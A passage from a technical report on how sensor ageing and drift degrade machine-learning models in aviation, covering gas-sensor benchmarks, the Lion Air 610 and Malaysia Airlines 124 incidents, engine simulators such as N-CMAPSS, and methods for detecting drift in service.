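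Slopes are also unreliable where the model had no training examples. For example, drift could push a hot engine's reading to 910 °C when the hottest training example was at 900 °C. As the reading rises beyond the training range, the output of a neural network made of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, eventually follows a straight line whose slope was never checked against data. A model built from decision trees gives the same output as at 900 °C, so further drift has no effect, but neither does a further rise caused by real wear.

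Several small drifts can together produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Exhaust temperature and fuel flow normally rise together. Suppose their normalised values, u and v, each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The difference u − v then has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the thermocouple drifts up by 0.5 and the fuel-flow meter drifts down by 0.5, both readings stay well within their usual ranges, but the difference moves by 1, about seven times its standard deviation.

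Ordinary training data barely constrains what a model does with such an input. Suppose one model estimates the life an engine has lost as 50u + 50v cycles, and another as 150u − 50v. With healthy sensors, their estimates typically differ by 14 cycles, while the overall spread of the estimates is about 100. After the two drifts, the errors cancel in the first model, but the second is wrong by 100 cycles. The first-order rule still gives the right errors because both models are linear, but an accuracy test on data from new sensors would hardly distinguish the two models.

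Feedback makes a system's output affect its next input, as when an autopilot follows a drifting altimeter, and it can multiply an error. Suppose a model calculates each estimate by multiplying its previous estimate by 0.9 and adding a term that falls by 3 cycles per °C. With a constant bias of 1 °C, a one-step test would show an error of 3 cycles, but over many steps the error would approach 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, or 30 cycles. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.9, the error would grow without limit.

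### Three years of ageing gas sensors

Outside aviation, researchers have measured how learned models fail as their sensors age. From January 2008 to February 2011, a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego repeatedly exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013) contains the resulting 13,910 measurements in ten chronological batches. Each gas changes the sensors' electrical resistance, and eight numbers describe each sensor's response, so a model receives 128 inputs. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, 2012) describes the same sensor array and tightly controlled conditions throughout, which makes ageing a more likely cause of change in the readings than weather or new equipment.

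Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, trained a small neural network on the first batch of gas sensor data, from months 1 and 2. The network classified the gas correctly in 93% of test samples from that batch, but in only 39% on average over the nine later batches. Random guessing among the six gases would be correct 17% of the time.

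Some of that loss may have arisen because the researchers subtracted each sensor's median within every batch. This removes a constant bias cleanly only if the mix of gases stays the same. Ammonia made up 16% of the first batch and 43% of the second, so the subtraction could have added another shift.

When Kim and colleagues adjusted the network using the correct answers for a fifth of each new batch, its average accuracy rose to 48%. Accuracy stayed at 38% when they used the network's own confident answers as labels instead. Training the network on all the batches that preceded each new one gave 89% accuracy without further correction, probably because the training data then included recent readings from aged sensors.

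Older kinds of classifier also deteriorated. In *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, Liu and Tang (2013) trained several on the first five batches and tested them on the last five. All of them lost accuracy as the time between training and test data grew, though the paper's own method lost it more slowly.

Accuracy figures from gas data need careful interpretation. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) found that in a different, 16-month data set, the laboratory had tested the gases in blocks, so the sensors' baseline readings often matched the identity of the gas. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising when a sample was taken. The rate of ageing also cannot be applied to aircraft, because metal-oxide sensors react chemically with the gases they measure.

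### A bound on how much performance can vary

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, extends the first-order rule from one moment to a whole period of service. Let r(t) be the model's average loss, a score for its errors, at time t. If the model stays frozen for a period T, the variance of r over that period satisfies

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(z)ż‖² dt

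J is the Jacobian, the gradient extended to models with several outputs, and ż is the speed at which the input moves. E is an average over inputs. The constant β limits how fast the loss can change as the model's output changes.

A quantity that changes slowly cannot move far from its average, and the proof uses a standard inequality to turn this into a limit on its variance. The chain rule then shows that the loss changes at most β times as fast as the output, whose rate of change is J(z)ż.

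In the engine example, the slope is −15 cycles per °C and the drift is 2 °C a year. If the loss is the error in cycles, β is 1. Over ten years, the bound on the standard deviation is 95 cycles. The error rises evenly from 0 to 300 cycles, which gives a standard deviation of 87, so the bound is close for steady drift.

The assumptions exclude some common events in an aircraft's life:

- The input must move continuously. An engine overhaul or a new sensor makes it jump, so the bound applies only between such events.
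- The loss must vary smoothly with the input, which rules out counting wrong alerts at a hard threshold.
- The loss must change only as fast as the model's output allows, and the right answer to a given input must not change over time.

A drifting sensor breaks the last condition because the correct answer for a given reading changes. The proof still works if each engine's correct answer stays fixed while its reading moves, since the loss then changes only when the model's output does. Landers ran one synthetic test of this kind, and the bound held but was loose.

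Making a model insensitive to an input can also cause errors. Landers built an artificial problem in which the right answer depended on the shifting input, then trained models whose output barely changed with that input. The bound failed in all 400 runs with this dependence, because the loss changed even though the output barely did. The paper therefore adds a second term for this effect, and the extended bound held in every run. An engine model that ignores exhaust temperature is unaffected by thermocouple drift, but it also misses wear that the temperature would reveal.

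The main practical test used the gas data. Landers trained networks on the first two batches, chose settings on the next three, and tested on the last five, leaving out toluene because several batches lack it. Some networks had a penalty during training for steep slopes, either in all directions or mainly in the four directions in which the sensors had drifted during the first five batches:

| Where training flattened the network | Accuracy | Average loss | Variance of loss |
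|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 58% | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Along expected drift only | 68% | 1.24 | 0.34 |
| Equally in all directions | 50% | 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Mostly along drift, tuned for low loss | 66% | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Mostly along drift, tuned for stability | 60% | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct gas. A network that gave each of the five gases a probability of 20% would have a loss of 1.61. The ordinary network was right far more often than random guessing would be, but its loss was still higher than 1.61 because it often gave a wrong gas a high probability. The network with equal flattening had the steadiest loss but the lowest accuracy, because the bound limits how much performance varies, not how bad it is.

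Knowing the direction of drift mattered. Flattening the network along four random directions gave 57% accuracy, no better than ordinary training. But finding the right directions required samples of known gas and concentration, and an airline rarely has the equivalent for a sensor in service. The results were weaker in two other tests when the directions came only from data collected before deployment. On air-quality sensors, the method reduced the average error in 7 of 10 runs but the variance of the error in only 4. The method did better on electricity demand, but a random pair of directions did too.

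### Sensors that agree on the wrong value

Airliners carry two or three copies of each of their most important sensors and compare the readings, but comparison cannot reveal a common-mode error, which all the copies share. Each sensor's error is c + d, where c is the shared part and d is the sensor's own. The difference between two sensors' readings is d₁ − d₂, because c cancels. If three altimeters of the same type have drifted for ten years and now read 78, 80 and 83 feet too high, they still agree to within 5 feet, and software that selects the middle value passes on an error of 80 feet.

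Averaging sensor readings helps little when their errors are correlated. If each of n sensors has an error with standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With σ = 50 feet and three sensors, this is 29 feet if the errors are independent and 47 feet if ρ = 0.8. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of sensors would only reduce it to 45 feet.

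Redundant sensors on one aircraft often share a design, an installation date and a history of heat, cold and vibration, so they can fail together. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), on control systems in nuclear plants, describes the same weakness in identical parts that do the same job in similar conditions. Using different designs reduces shared failures but never eliminates them.

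Replacing one old sensor makes the hidden error visible as a disagreement, but the vote can then favour the inaccurate sensors. If the altimeter that read 83 feet high is replaced with a perfect one, the errors are 78, 80 and 0 feet. The middle value is still 78 feet too high, and the new sensor looks faulty because it disagrees with the other two.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which covers cars that combine cameras, radar and laser ranging, warns that redundancy may fail when the sensors degrade in correlated ways. Wear combined with an outside disturbance can look like ordinary clutter in the scene, and detectors designed for single faults may miss it.

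### Lion Air 610 and Malaysia Airlines 124

Two flights show how automation can respond to a plausible but wrong reading. Neither involved machine learning or slow drift, so it is an inference that an aged sensor could cause similar errors in a learned model.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor the day before. A Florida company had serviced the replacement in 2017, according to Arkansas Online (2019). After take-off, the new sensor's reading differed from the right sensor's by 21 degrees. Calibration can introduce an error, as it also did before the 2008 crash of a B-2 bomber.

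The sensor still followed the aircraft's movements, but with a bias of about 21 degrees. At one point the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3. A range check alone would not reject the 18-degree reading, because an aircraft close to a stall can reach that angle. The error also affected the altitude reading through the static-pressure correction. Shortly after take-off, the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570.

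The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. It relied on a single sensor, a design choice that the final accident report criticised, according to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*. When the sensor is correct, the measured angle falls as the nose drops and MCAS stops, but the biased sensor kept reading high. Whenever the pilots used the electric trim to raise the nose, they also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. Boeing had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one because it assumed pilots would trim out each movement.

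The sensor was only one cause of the crash. AVweb also lists pilot performance and maintenance lapses. Another crew had flown the aircraft with the same bias the previous evening and landed safely after switching off the electric trim.

A comparison with the right sensor would have revealed the 21-degree difference, but not which sensor was wrong. One option in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) is to disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if the two readings differ by more than a set amount. Disabling the function works if the aircraft can do without it. The comparison would not help if both sensors had drifted together.

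On Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, software resumed using a sensor that it had already rejected. On 1 August 2005, the Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its nose pitched up. The aircraft rose to about 41,000 feet and slowed from 270 to 158 knots, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007). The pilots disconnected the autopilot and returned safely.

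The aircraft's main inertial unit had six accelerometers. One had failed in June 2001 and could still produce large false values, so the software excluded it. The unit stored a record of the failure, but the software did not check that record after a restart. This had no visible effect for four years. When another accelerometer failed on the day of the flight, the software excluded that one and resumed using the one that had failed in 2001.

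Meanwhile, the unit had been losing its spare capacity. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but the rules did not require the airline to replace the unit because it could tolerate these faults. The first pitch-up was less severe than it would otherwise have been because the flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limited the false values. Analysis during development had suggested that such false values could not occur and that this protection was unnecessary, but Boeing kept it.

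According to the ATSB, none of the manufacturers' certification tests of the inertial unit reproduced the sequence that caused the upset: an accelerometer failure with a high output, a restart, and then a second large failure while the first accelerometer's output was still high.

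## Why simulation misses ageing

Developers rely on simulation because real ageing takes decades and engine failures are rare. A simulator calculates the true state of an engine or aircraft from physical equations, then adds sensor errors to produce the readings the model receives. If those errors are too simple, the model can do well in every simulated test and still fail on an old aircraft.

### A sensor that never gets old

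The usual simulated sensor is z = x + noise, and the noise is as strong on the last flight as on the first. In the measurement equation, s and b stay at zero for the aircraft's whole life. Engineers once made a similar assumption about altimetry errors, which they expected to stay constant. Real sensor errors grow over years, and sensors of the same type may drift together, whereas simulated noise is usually independent for each sensor. Errors can also differ between aircraft, so one aircraft's thermocouple may read 3 °C high and another's 2 °C low. They also jump when mechanics recalibrate or replace a part.

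Independent noise also makes a simulated sensor more informative than a real one. Averaging removes most of the noise, so a model can learn to rely on differences of a few tenths of a degree. On a real engine, a bias of 3 °C would obscure those differences.

Camera simulators tend to vary the weather but not the condition of the camera. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe a German Aerospace Center simulator that can produce different daylight, rain, snow and fog for tasks such as vision-based landing. The conditions they list do not include hazy windows, damaged pixels or crooked mounts.

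### NASA's simulated engines

Much of the research on predicting engine life uses data from C-MAPSS, NASA's computer model of a large airliner engine. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, describes the data they generated with it for a 2008 competition. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear, then loses efficiency and flow capacity at an exponential rate. It fails when any one of several operating margins reaches zero. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* treats the starting wear and manufacturing variation as normal and does not disclose them to the user. The simulation includes differences between engines, but it does not include sensor ageing.

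*A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) still uses the data set and lists 709 training engines, which fail after 128 to 543 flights. By comparison, a CFM56-7B24 would take about 17,600 flights to use up its temperature margin at the rates in the previous sections.

Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*, set out to narrow this gap. They warned that algorithms developed on the available data sets often could not be transferred to real applications. C-MAPSS provides one snapshot of readings per flight, while their successor, N-CMAPSS, simulates climb, cruise and descent for 128 engines. The procedure has five steps:

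1. The altitude, speed, throttle setting and inlet temperature recorded on a real jet go into the engine model.
2. Each component starts with a random loss of up to 1% and loses another 0.1% per flight.
3. A fault begins once a component has handled a randomly chosen amount of energy. In one set, this happened at flight 19 for an engine on long routes and at flight 36 for one on short routes.
4. The damage then grows as exp(atᵇ) − 1, where t is the number of flights since the fault began. The designers drew a from the range 0.001 to 0.003 and b from 1.4 to 1.6. With a = 0.002 and b = 1.5, the damage after 40 flights is ten times the damage after 10.
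5. Random noise is the last addition to the simulated sensor readings.

The simulated noise is 65 decibels below the signal, or roughly 0.6 °C for a temperature of about 1,000 K. The team took this level from published figures because it had no real data on noise. The simulation does not explicitly model maintenance. Small random variations let an engine's health improve slightly between flights, but nothing resembles the 75 °C drop that an overhaul can cause.

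When a simulator uses recorded flights as input, it treats the recorded values as true. If the inlet temperature sensor on the original jet read 2 K high, the simulator would calculate how an engine behaves in air 2 K warmer than it actually was, and all the simulated readings would agree with one another. On the real jet, the engine responds to the true temperature, so the inlet reading disagrees with the others.

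The short simulated lives also make realistic drift hard to add. N-CMAPSS engines last for around 100 flights, which an airliner making 1,600 flights a year completes in 23 days. A thermocouple that drifts 2 °C a year would drift only 0.13 °C in that time, well below the noise. A researcher could speed up the drift along with the wear, but would have to guess their relative rates.

### What high benchmark scores leave untested

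Neural networks now predict the remaining life of these simulated engines closely. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) tested four common types on the cruise portions of N-CMAPSS flights, and the best had a typical error of 3.5 flights. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because for each run the paper reports the lowest test error reached at any point in training. It also capped the target at 28 to 43 flights, depending on the data set, so a network did not have to distinguish a new engine from one with 50 flights left.

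Small choices in the test changed which network ranked first. On cruise data, the best network had an error of 3.46 flights and the runner-up 3.89, but on complete flights the runner-up had a slightly lower error, at 2.95 against 3.00. Cheng and Miao also compared the methods of 15 other studies. At least three of those studies gave their models values that the simulator calculates but no instrument on the engine measures, such as the airflow through a component.

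Even research on distribution shift often uses only simulated engines. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) compares methods for adapting a model to engines that differ from those in its training data. It tests these methods on C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS, so both the training engines and the new ones are simulated.

### Safran's test on real engines

Researchers at the French manufacturer Safran Aircraft Engines have tried the same approach on simulated and real engines. In *Assessing Aircraft Engine Wear through Simulation Techniques* (2024), Madane, Lacaille and colleagues trained a neural-network simulator only on flights of healthy N-CMAPSS engines. The simulator used the flight conditions to calculate the 14 sensor readings an unworn engine would give, and the team compared these with the readings of worn engines.

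The simulator's error grew as an engine wore but stayed nearly constant within any one flight. A second network predicted the next flight's error from those of the previous three. Adding this prediction to the simulator's output kept the remaining error low throughout the engine's life. N-CMAPSS includes no repairs, so the team imitated them by splicing in flights from a less worn engine, and the method worked there too.

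In 2025 Madane, Lacaille and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Modeling of Progressive Wear in Aircraft Engines for Predictive Maintenance*, used recordings made once per second during real flights. In these recordings, the offset between the healthy simulator and the real engine varied with the phase of flight instead of staying constant.

One offset is not enough to correct a simulator whose error varies with the phase of flight. Suppose an engine runs hotter than the simulator predicts by 12 °C in the climb, 6 °C in cruise and 3 °C in the descent. Adding the average of 7 °C to every prediction leaves errors of 5 °C in the climb, 1 °C in cruise and 4 °C in the descent, so the prediction for the descent is worse than before.

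The team therefore split each flight into three phases and selected the steady stretches, where wear should appear as a persistent bias. For each sensor and phase, they took the 75th percentile of the differences, which is less sensitive to outliers than an average. A small neural network trained separately for each engine and phase converted these values into a correction. The table gives the resulting root-mean-square errors in exhaust temperature. The paper does not state the unit, which is presumably °C.

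| Phase | Healthy simulator | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cruise | 14.49 | 12.42 | 14.3% |
| Cruise | 5.51 | 4.72 | 14.3% |
| After cruise | 18.22 | 15.38 | 15.6% |

Madane and colleagues call the improvement moderate. The correction removed 27 to 29% of the squared error. Much of the remaining error probably arises because the simulator models rapid throttle changes poorly, since errors are far smaller in cruise. As written, the equations correct each flight partly with differences measured on that same flight. The figures therefore measure how well the method reconstructs a flight, which is easier than predicting the next one.

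A plot of the exhaust-temperature difference over one engine's whole life shows four cycles of gradual decline followed by a sudden recovery, and the recoveries matched known maintenance. The decline is puzzling because the paper defines the difference as measured minus simulated, which should rise as a worn engine runs hotter. The chart may use the opposite sign.

Madane and colleagues found that the simulator was highly accurate even before correction, because regular maintenance limits wear and large discrepancies were uncommon. A simulator of healthy engines may therefore be good enough for many purposes. This applies more to the engine than to its sensors, since washing a compressor does not recalibrate a thermocouple. If the thermocouple drifted, the correction network would learn the drift together with the wear.

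### Maintenance in real and simulated fleets

An earlier study of a real fleet found the same sawtooth pattern. In *Predictive Modeling of High-Bypass Turbofan Engine Deterioration* (2013), Brasco, Eklund and colleagues analysed three years of flights by engines of one type for General Electric. They trained a small neural network to predict exhaust temperature from flight conditions, with no information about the engine's age. The residual climbed steadily, fell by a few degrees at what appeared to be maintenance, and climbed again.

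The team had no maintenance records, so it looked for downward jumps and for gaps of more than five days between flights. The software found 80 to 90% of the jumps that a person could see in the charts, but some of those jumps might have come from new thermocouples rather than repaired engines.

Wear rates also differed between engines and airlines. Dust and passenger weight clearly affected the rate in dry climates, but their effect was almost negligible in equatorial climates. A simulator that draws every engine's wear rate from one range would miss how wear depends on where an airline flies.

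Simulated fleets can include maintenance. The data for the PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025) included compressor washes and workshop visits, and contestants had to predict how many flights remained before the next event of each type. In *Maintenance Service Events Prediction Modeling of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines*, Pankaj, Joshi and colleagues trace the data to a NASA simulation of an engine called the AGTF30. Each workshop visit restored less of an engine's health than the one before, and engines that flew over a wider range of speeds and altitudes wore faster. The challenge description does not mention sensor drift.

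Even so, results on one group of simulated engines did not reliably predict results on the next. Pankaj's team, from the software company MathWorks, came first on the four test engines with a score of 0.35, where lower is better. On four further engines it scored 97.69 and came 13th. Han and Liang, in *Estimating Cycles to Maintenance Events For Jet Engines Using Engine-specific Measurement Residual*, report that all of the top five test entries did much worse on the further engines, including their own, whose score rose from 21 to 129.

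The cause is uncertain. Han and Liang note that with only 47 samples, one bad prediction could dominate a score. They also found that the relation between sensor readings and remaining life differed from engine to engine. Wider flight ranges cannot be the whole explanation, because each group of four contained two engines with wider ranges. MathWorks had also adjusted some predictions by hand to allow for the simulation's abrupt stop at 20,000 flights, a cue that would not exist in a real fleet.

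### Randomised errors in training

Developers can add ageing to a simulator by giving each simulated engine different sensor errors, a technique called domain randomisation. Each error has to persist through the engine's simulated life, because drawing a new one for every reading would only add noise.

Randomisation teaches a model to discount a sensor, and that has a price. Suppose a model estimates how far an engine's true temperature is from the fleet average, and that these differences have a standard deviation of 10 °C. The reading is z = x + b, and the biases in training have a standard deviation of σ. The best estimate is then kz, where k = 100/(100 + σ²). The table shows the typical error for a perfect sensor and for one that reads 5 °C high:

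| Spread of biases in training (σ) | k | Error, perfect sensor | Error, sensor 5 °C high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1.00 | 0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 2 °C | 0.96 | 0.4 °C | 4.8 °C |
| 5 °C | 0.80 | 2.0 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 10 °C | 0.50 | 5.0 °C | 5.6 °C |

A narrow range barely helps with the drifted sensor, and a very wide one makes the estimate worse for both sensors. The best range in the table reduces the error only from 5.0 to 4.5 °C, because a single reading contains no information about its own bias.

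Randomisation is more useful when several sensors respond to the same change, but the designer must also get the correlations between their errors right. Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, and the designer gives each an independent bias with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The trained model relies on their average and has an expected error of 3.3 °C. If real sensors of that type drift together by the same amount, the error is 4.6 °C, but the designer's simulated tests would still show 3.3 °C.

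Landers's experiment with ageing gas sensors supports the same conclusion, although it penalised steep slopes instead of randomising errors. The penalty improved accuracy only when it targeted the directions of past drift.

### Injected faults

In fault injection, a tester adds a chosen error to a simulator or a recording and observes how the system responds. The tester knows exactly when the error began and how large it is, which is rarely true of an aged sensor in service. Injection is therefore a good way to find the smallest bias that an alarm can detect, as Kobayashi and Simon did for engine sensors.

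The main difficulty is the number of possible fault combinations. N-CMAPSS engines have 14 sensors. If each can drift up, drift down or stay accurate, there are 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations, not counting differences in the size and speed of each drift. Testers therefore concentrate on the faults they expect, often one at a time. Testing single faults would not reproduce the upset on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, which required two failures with a restart between them.

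Adding an error to a recording can also mislead if a controller uses the sensor. Suppose a tester adds 100 feet to a recorded altitude. The recording then shows an aircraft cruising 100 feet too high, whereas a real autopilot would have lowered the aircraft until the altimeter showed the right level. To reproduce that response, the tester must inject the error into a simulation that includes the autopilot.

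### Ageing parts faster

Laboratories can age real parts quickly to see how they drift instead of guessing. A NASA tutorial on predicting failures (2010) lists accelerated-ageing test rigs among the agency's ways of checking research findings, along with hardware-in-the-loop experiments, which connect a real component to a simulation of the rest of the system.

Heat is a common way to speed up ageing. For many chemical processes, the Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration:

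A = exp[(E/k_B)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, the barrier the process has to overcome. k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. If a part normally works at 55 °C and a laboratory keeps it at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, an E of 0.7 electronvolts makes the process run about 78 times faster, and the test represents nearly nine years of continuous use. If E is 0.5, the factor is 22 and the test represents two and a half years. An error of 0.2 electronvolts in the assumed E therefore changes the apparent age by a factor of more than three.

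Heat also accelerates only some kinds of ageing. It does not reproduce years of vibration, a scratched window or a worn probe, and heating a camera might even remove some of its hot pixels. A neutron beam can age a camera's pixels but not its lens mount. Separate tests can miss interactions, such as a seal that hardens with heat and then cracks under vibration. The best check is to compare the results with parts from service, as Thales does for its pressure sensors, but this requires parts that have flown for years.

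### Simulators learned from fleet data

A simulator trained on fleet records, like Safran's, can pick up details a designer would not think to specify. How much data it needs depends on how many engines it must cover. Jung, Son and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for an ML-Based Predictive Turbofan Engine Health Model*, compared models for individual members of an engine family with one large general model. The general model was about as accurate but needed 45 to 300 times as much data.

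The uncertainty in such models can be large compared with sensor drift. Jung and colleagues report values of 29 to 40 °C for a measure that combines the width of a model's uncertainty intervals with how often they contain the true value. If the intervals are about that wide, a 10 °C drift could easily fit inside them.

A learned simulator also copies whatever errors the fleet's sensors had. If the thermocouples on the "healthy" training engines read 3 °C high on average, a new, accurate thermocouple will appear to read low.

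When the first airframe of a new aircraft type is three years old, the type's records contain no data on sensors in their twentieth year, so a simulator trained on those records can only extrapolate to that age.

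## Detecting drift in service

Slow drift is hard to detect because each reading differs so little from the one before. An altimeter that drifts by 10 feet a year drifts about 0.03 feet a day, while measurements of its error from outside the aircraft can be off by more than 20 feet. Onboard checks must produce a result within seconds, so they mostly catch large errors. On the ground, an airline can combine data from months or years of flights and find much smaller errors.

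### Comparing redundant sensors

The simplest onboard check compares two sensors that measure the same quantity. For example, crews in reduced-separation airspace confirm that their two main altimeters agree to within 200 feet. If one altimeter drifts by 10 feet a year and the other stays accurate, the difference takes 20 years to reach that limit. If both drift upwards, at 10 and 7 feet a year, after 25 years they will read 250 and 175 feet too high but differ by only 75 feet.

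An airline learns more by recording the difference between the two altimeters' readings on every flight than by waiting for it to cross a limit. Weather affects both altimeters equally and cancels out, so even a few feet of change a year can show up as a trend. The trend does not show which altimeter has changed, and it does not reveal drift that affects both equally.

### Predicting one sensor from the others

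A model can also predict one sensor's reading from the other sensors, so that a faulty sensor produces a large residual. Dahiya and Gupta's *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested this mainly on a truck engine, but also on simulated jet engines. The jet data came from Yildirim, Bolemant and Noethen's *Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench* (2026), a data set in which engine wear, flight conditions and sensor faults affect the readings at the same time.

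Dahiya and Gupta used 140 engines to train a predictor for each of 14 sensors, based on the other 13 and four operating variables. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy readings would exceed it, and tested the system on 84 other engines. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error on healthy data:

| Size of the sensor error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5σ | 4.5% |
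| 0.5–1σ | 4.8% |
| 1–2σ | 8.8% |
| 2–3σ | 9.6% |
| 3–5σ | 75.7% |
| Above 5σ | 100% |

The alarm also went off on 5.1% of healthy readings, so for errors below 1σ it did no better than chance. If σ were 4 °C, a thermocouple that drifted by 2 °C a year would take six years to reach 3σ, where detection becomes likely.

These alarms used one set of readings at a time, and combining several sets helps. In a test on the truck engine, the system identified the type of fault correctly 43% of the time from one operating point and 93% of the time from twenty. When the full system issued a diagnosis, it was correct for 96% of constant offsets but only 63% of scale-factor errors. It also usually misdiagnosed faults outside the five types it was built to identify. When Dahiya and Gupta tested it on stuck sensors, two simultaneous faults, or offsets that varied with engine load, it reported one of those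 five types in at least 90% of cases. An ageing sensor's error could easily vary with load.

The model that predicted healthy readings most accurately was not the best at detecting faults. Two kinds of model predicted healthy readings almost equally well, but one identified the faulty sensor 93% of the time and the other only 78%. Developers therefore need to test detectors on faults, because accuracy on healthy data can be misleading. They also need to keep the original predictor, because retraining it on recent flights teaches it the drifted relation and returns the residual to zero, which hides the drift.

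Prediction can also reveal errors in motion sensors. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, simulated a drone whose inertial sensor biases grew during flight. A separate program predicted the drone's next state from its current state and control commands, then averaged the prediction errors over a short window. It raised an alarm when the average rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its normal level. On average, the alarm came 6.8 seconds before the drone became visibly unstable, while the median position error was still below 0.12 metres.

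The program raised no false alarms in 20 normal runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as one flight in seven. Ageing also happens over a much longer timescale than these runs. A gyroscope that drifts over ten years has almost the same bias at the start and end of a flight, so the prediction error would not grow in between. The program could detect such a bias only by comparing it with a baseline from when the sensor was new, and only if the bias was large enough.

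### DLR's flight tests

A range check compares a model's operating conditions with the limits of its operational design domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of such a monitor at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The researchers wanted to know whether an air taxi could use a camera and a neural network to find people on its landing site. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

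Within a permitted area, the monitor accepted heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team based these limits on its training data and engineering judgement. It then flew the same route twelve times, including six flights with deliberately unsuitable settings, such as a height of 80 metres or a camera tilted by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them by hand.

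| | All labelled images | Images inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly excluded conditions in which the network did badly, but even within the limits the network missed 13% of the mannequins. The size of the improvement depends on how many unsuitable flights the team chose to make. The monitor showed its warnings to an operator on the ground and had no connection to the autopilot.

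Ageing could cause errors in the monitor as well as the network. The monitor calculated height by subtracting mapped terrain elevation from the drone's satellite-derived altitude, which avoids the drift of a pressure sensor. But it took the camera angle from the drone's attitude, so if the camera's bracket bent by 15 degrees, the monitor would still report an acceptable angle as long as the drone flew level.

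The system also had an out-of-distribution detector, which compared each image with the training images on brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the share of pixels on edges. To imitate a sensor fault, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 without it.

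This is a wide gap, but tape blurs the image severely and all at once. A gradually scratched window would pass through every value in between, and the edge value also depends on the scene. The detector would almost certainly miss hot pixels. In the earlier estimate, about 2,500 of the 5 million pixels in an airliner's camera are hot after 25 years. Even if each one created nine edge pixels, the edge value would rise by less than 0.005.

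Checking each property separately can also miss an unusual combination. Torens and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis distance, d, which takes account of how the properties normally vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measured properties, μ is their average in training, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how strongly they vary together. The same formula works for engine sensors. In the earlier example of small, opposite drifts in exhaust temperature and fuel flow, d is about 7, even though each reading looks ordinary on its own.

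### How an image monitor responds to gradual damage

Dario and colleagues used the same four properties in their runway-detection experiment, so readers can follow how the monitor responds as an image gets worse. The monitor rejected any image with at least one property outside its usual range in training.

| Images | Runway detector wrong | Rejected by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 19% |
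| Frosted blur, small | 27% | 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% |
| Frosted blur, large | 41% | 72% |
| Defocus, small | 25% | 34% |
| Defocus, medium | 42% | 100% |
| Pixel noise, small | 32% | 100% |

Frosted blur, which probably best matches a scratched window, doubled the runway detector's error rate before the monitor rejected any more images than usual, so an airline that tracked the rejection rate would have had no warning. Defocus raised the rejection rate early, but at medium strength the monitor rejected every image, including the 58% that the runway detector still handled correctly. A gradually ageing lens could therefore make the whole function unavailable over a fairly short period.

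The monitor also discarded correct results for 15% of clean images, while catching errors in 4%. Adding a check on the aircraft's position and attitude and another on the network's internal values reduced the remaining errors from 16% to 10.5% of images, but the three checks together discarded correct results for 31% of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves availability too low for a safety-critical system.

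### Adding up small deviations

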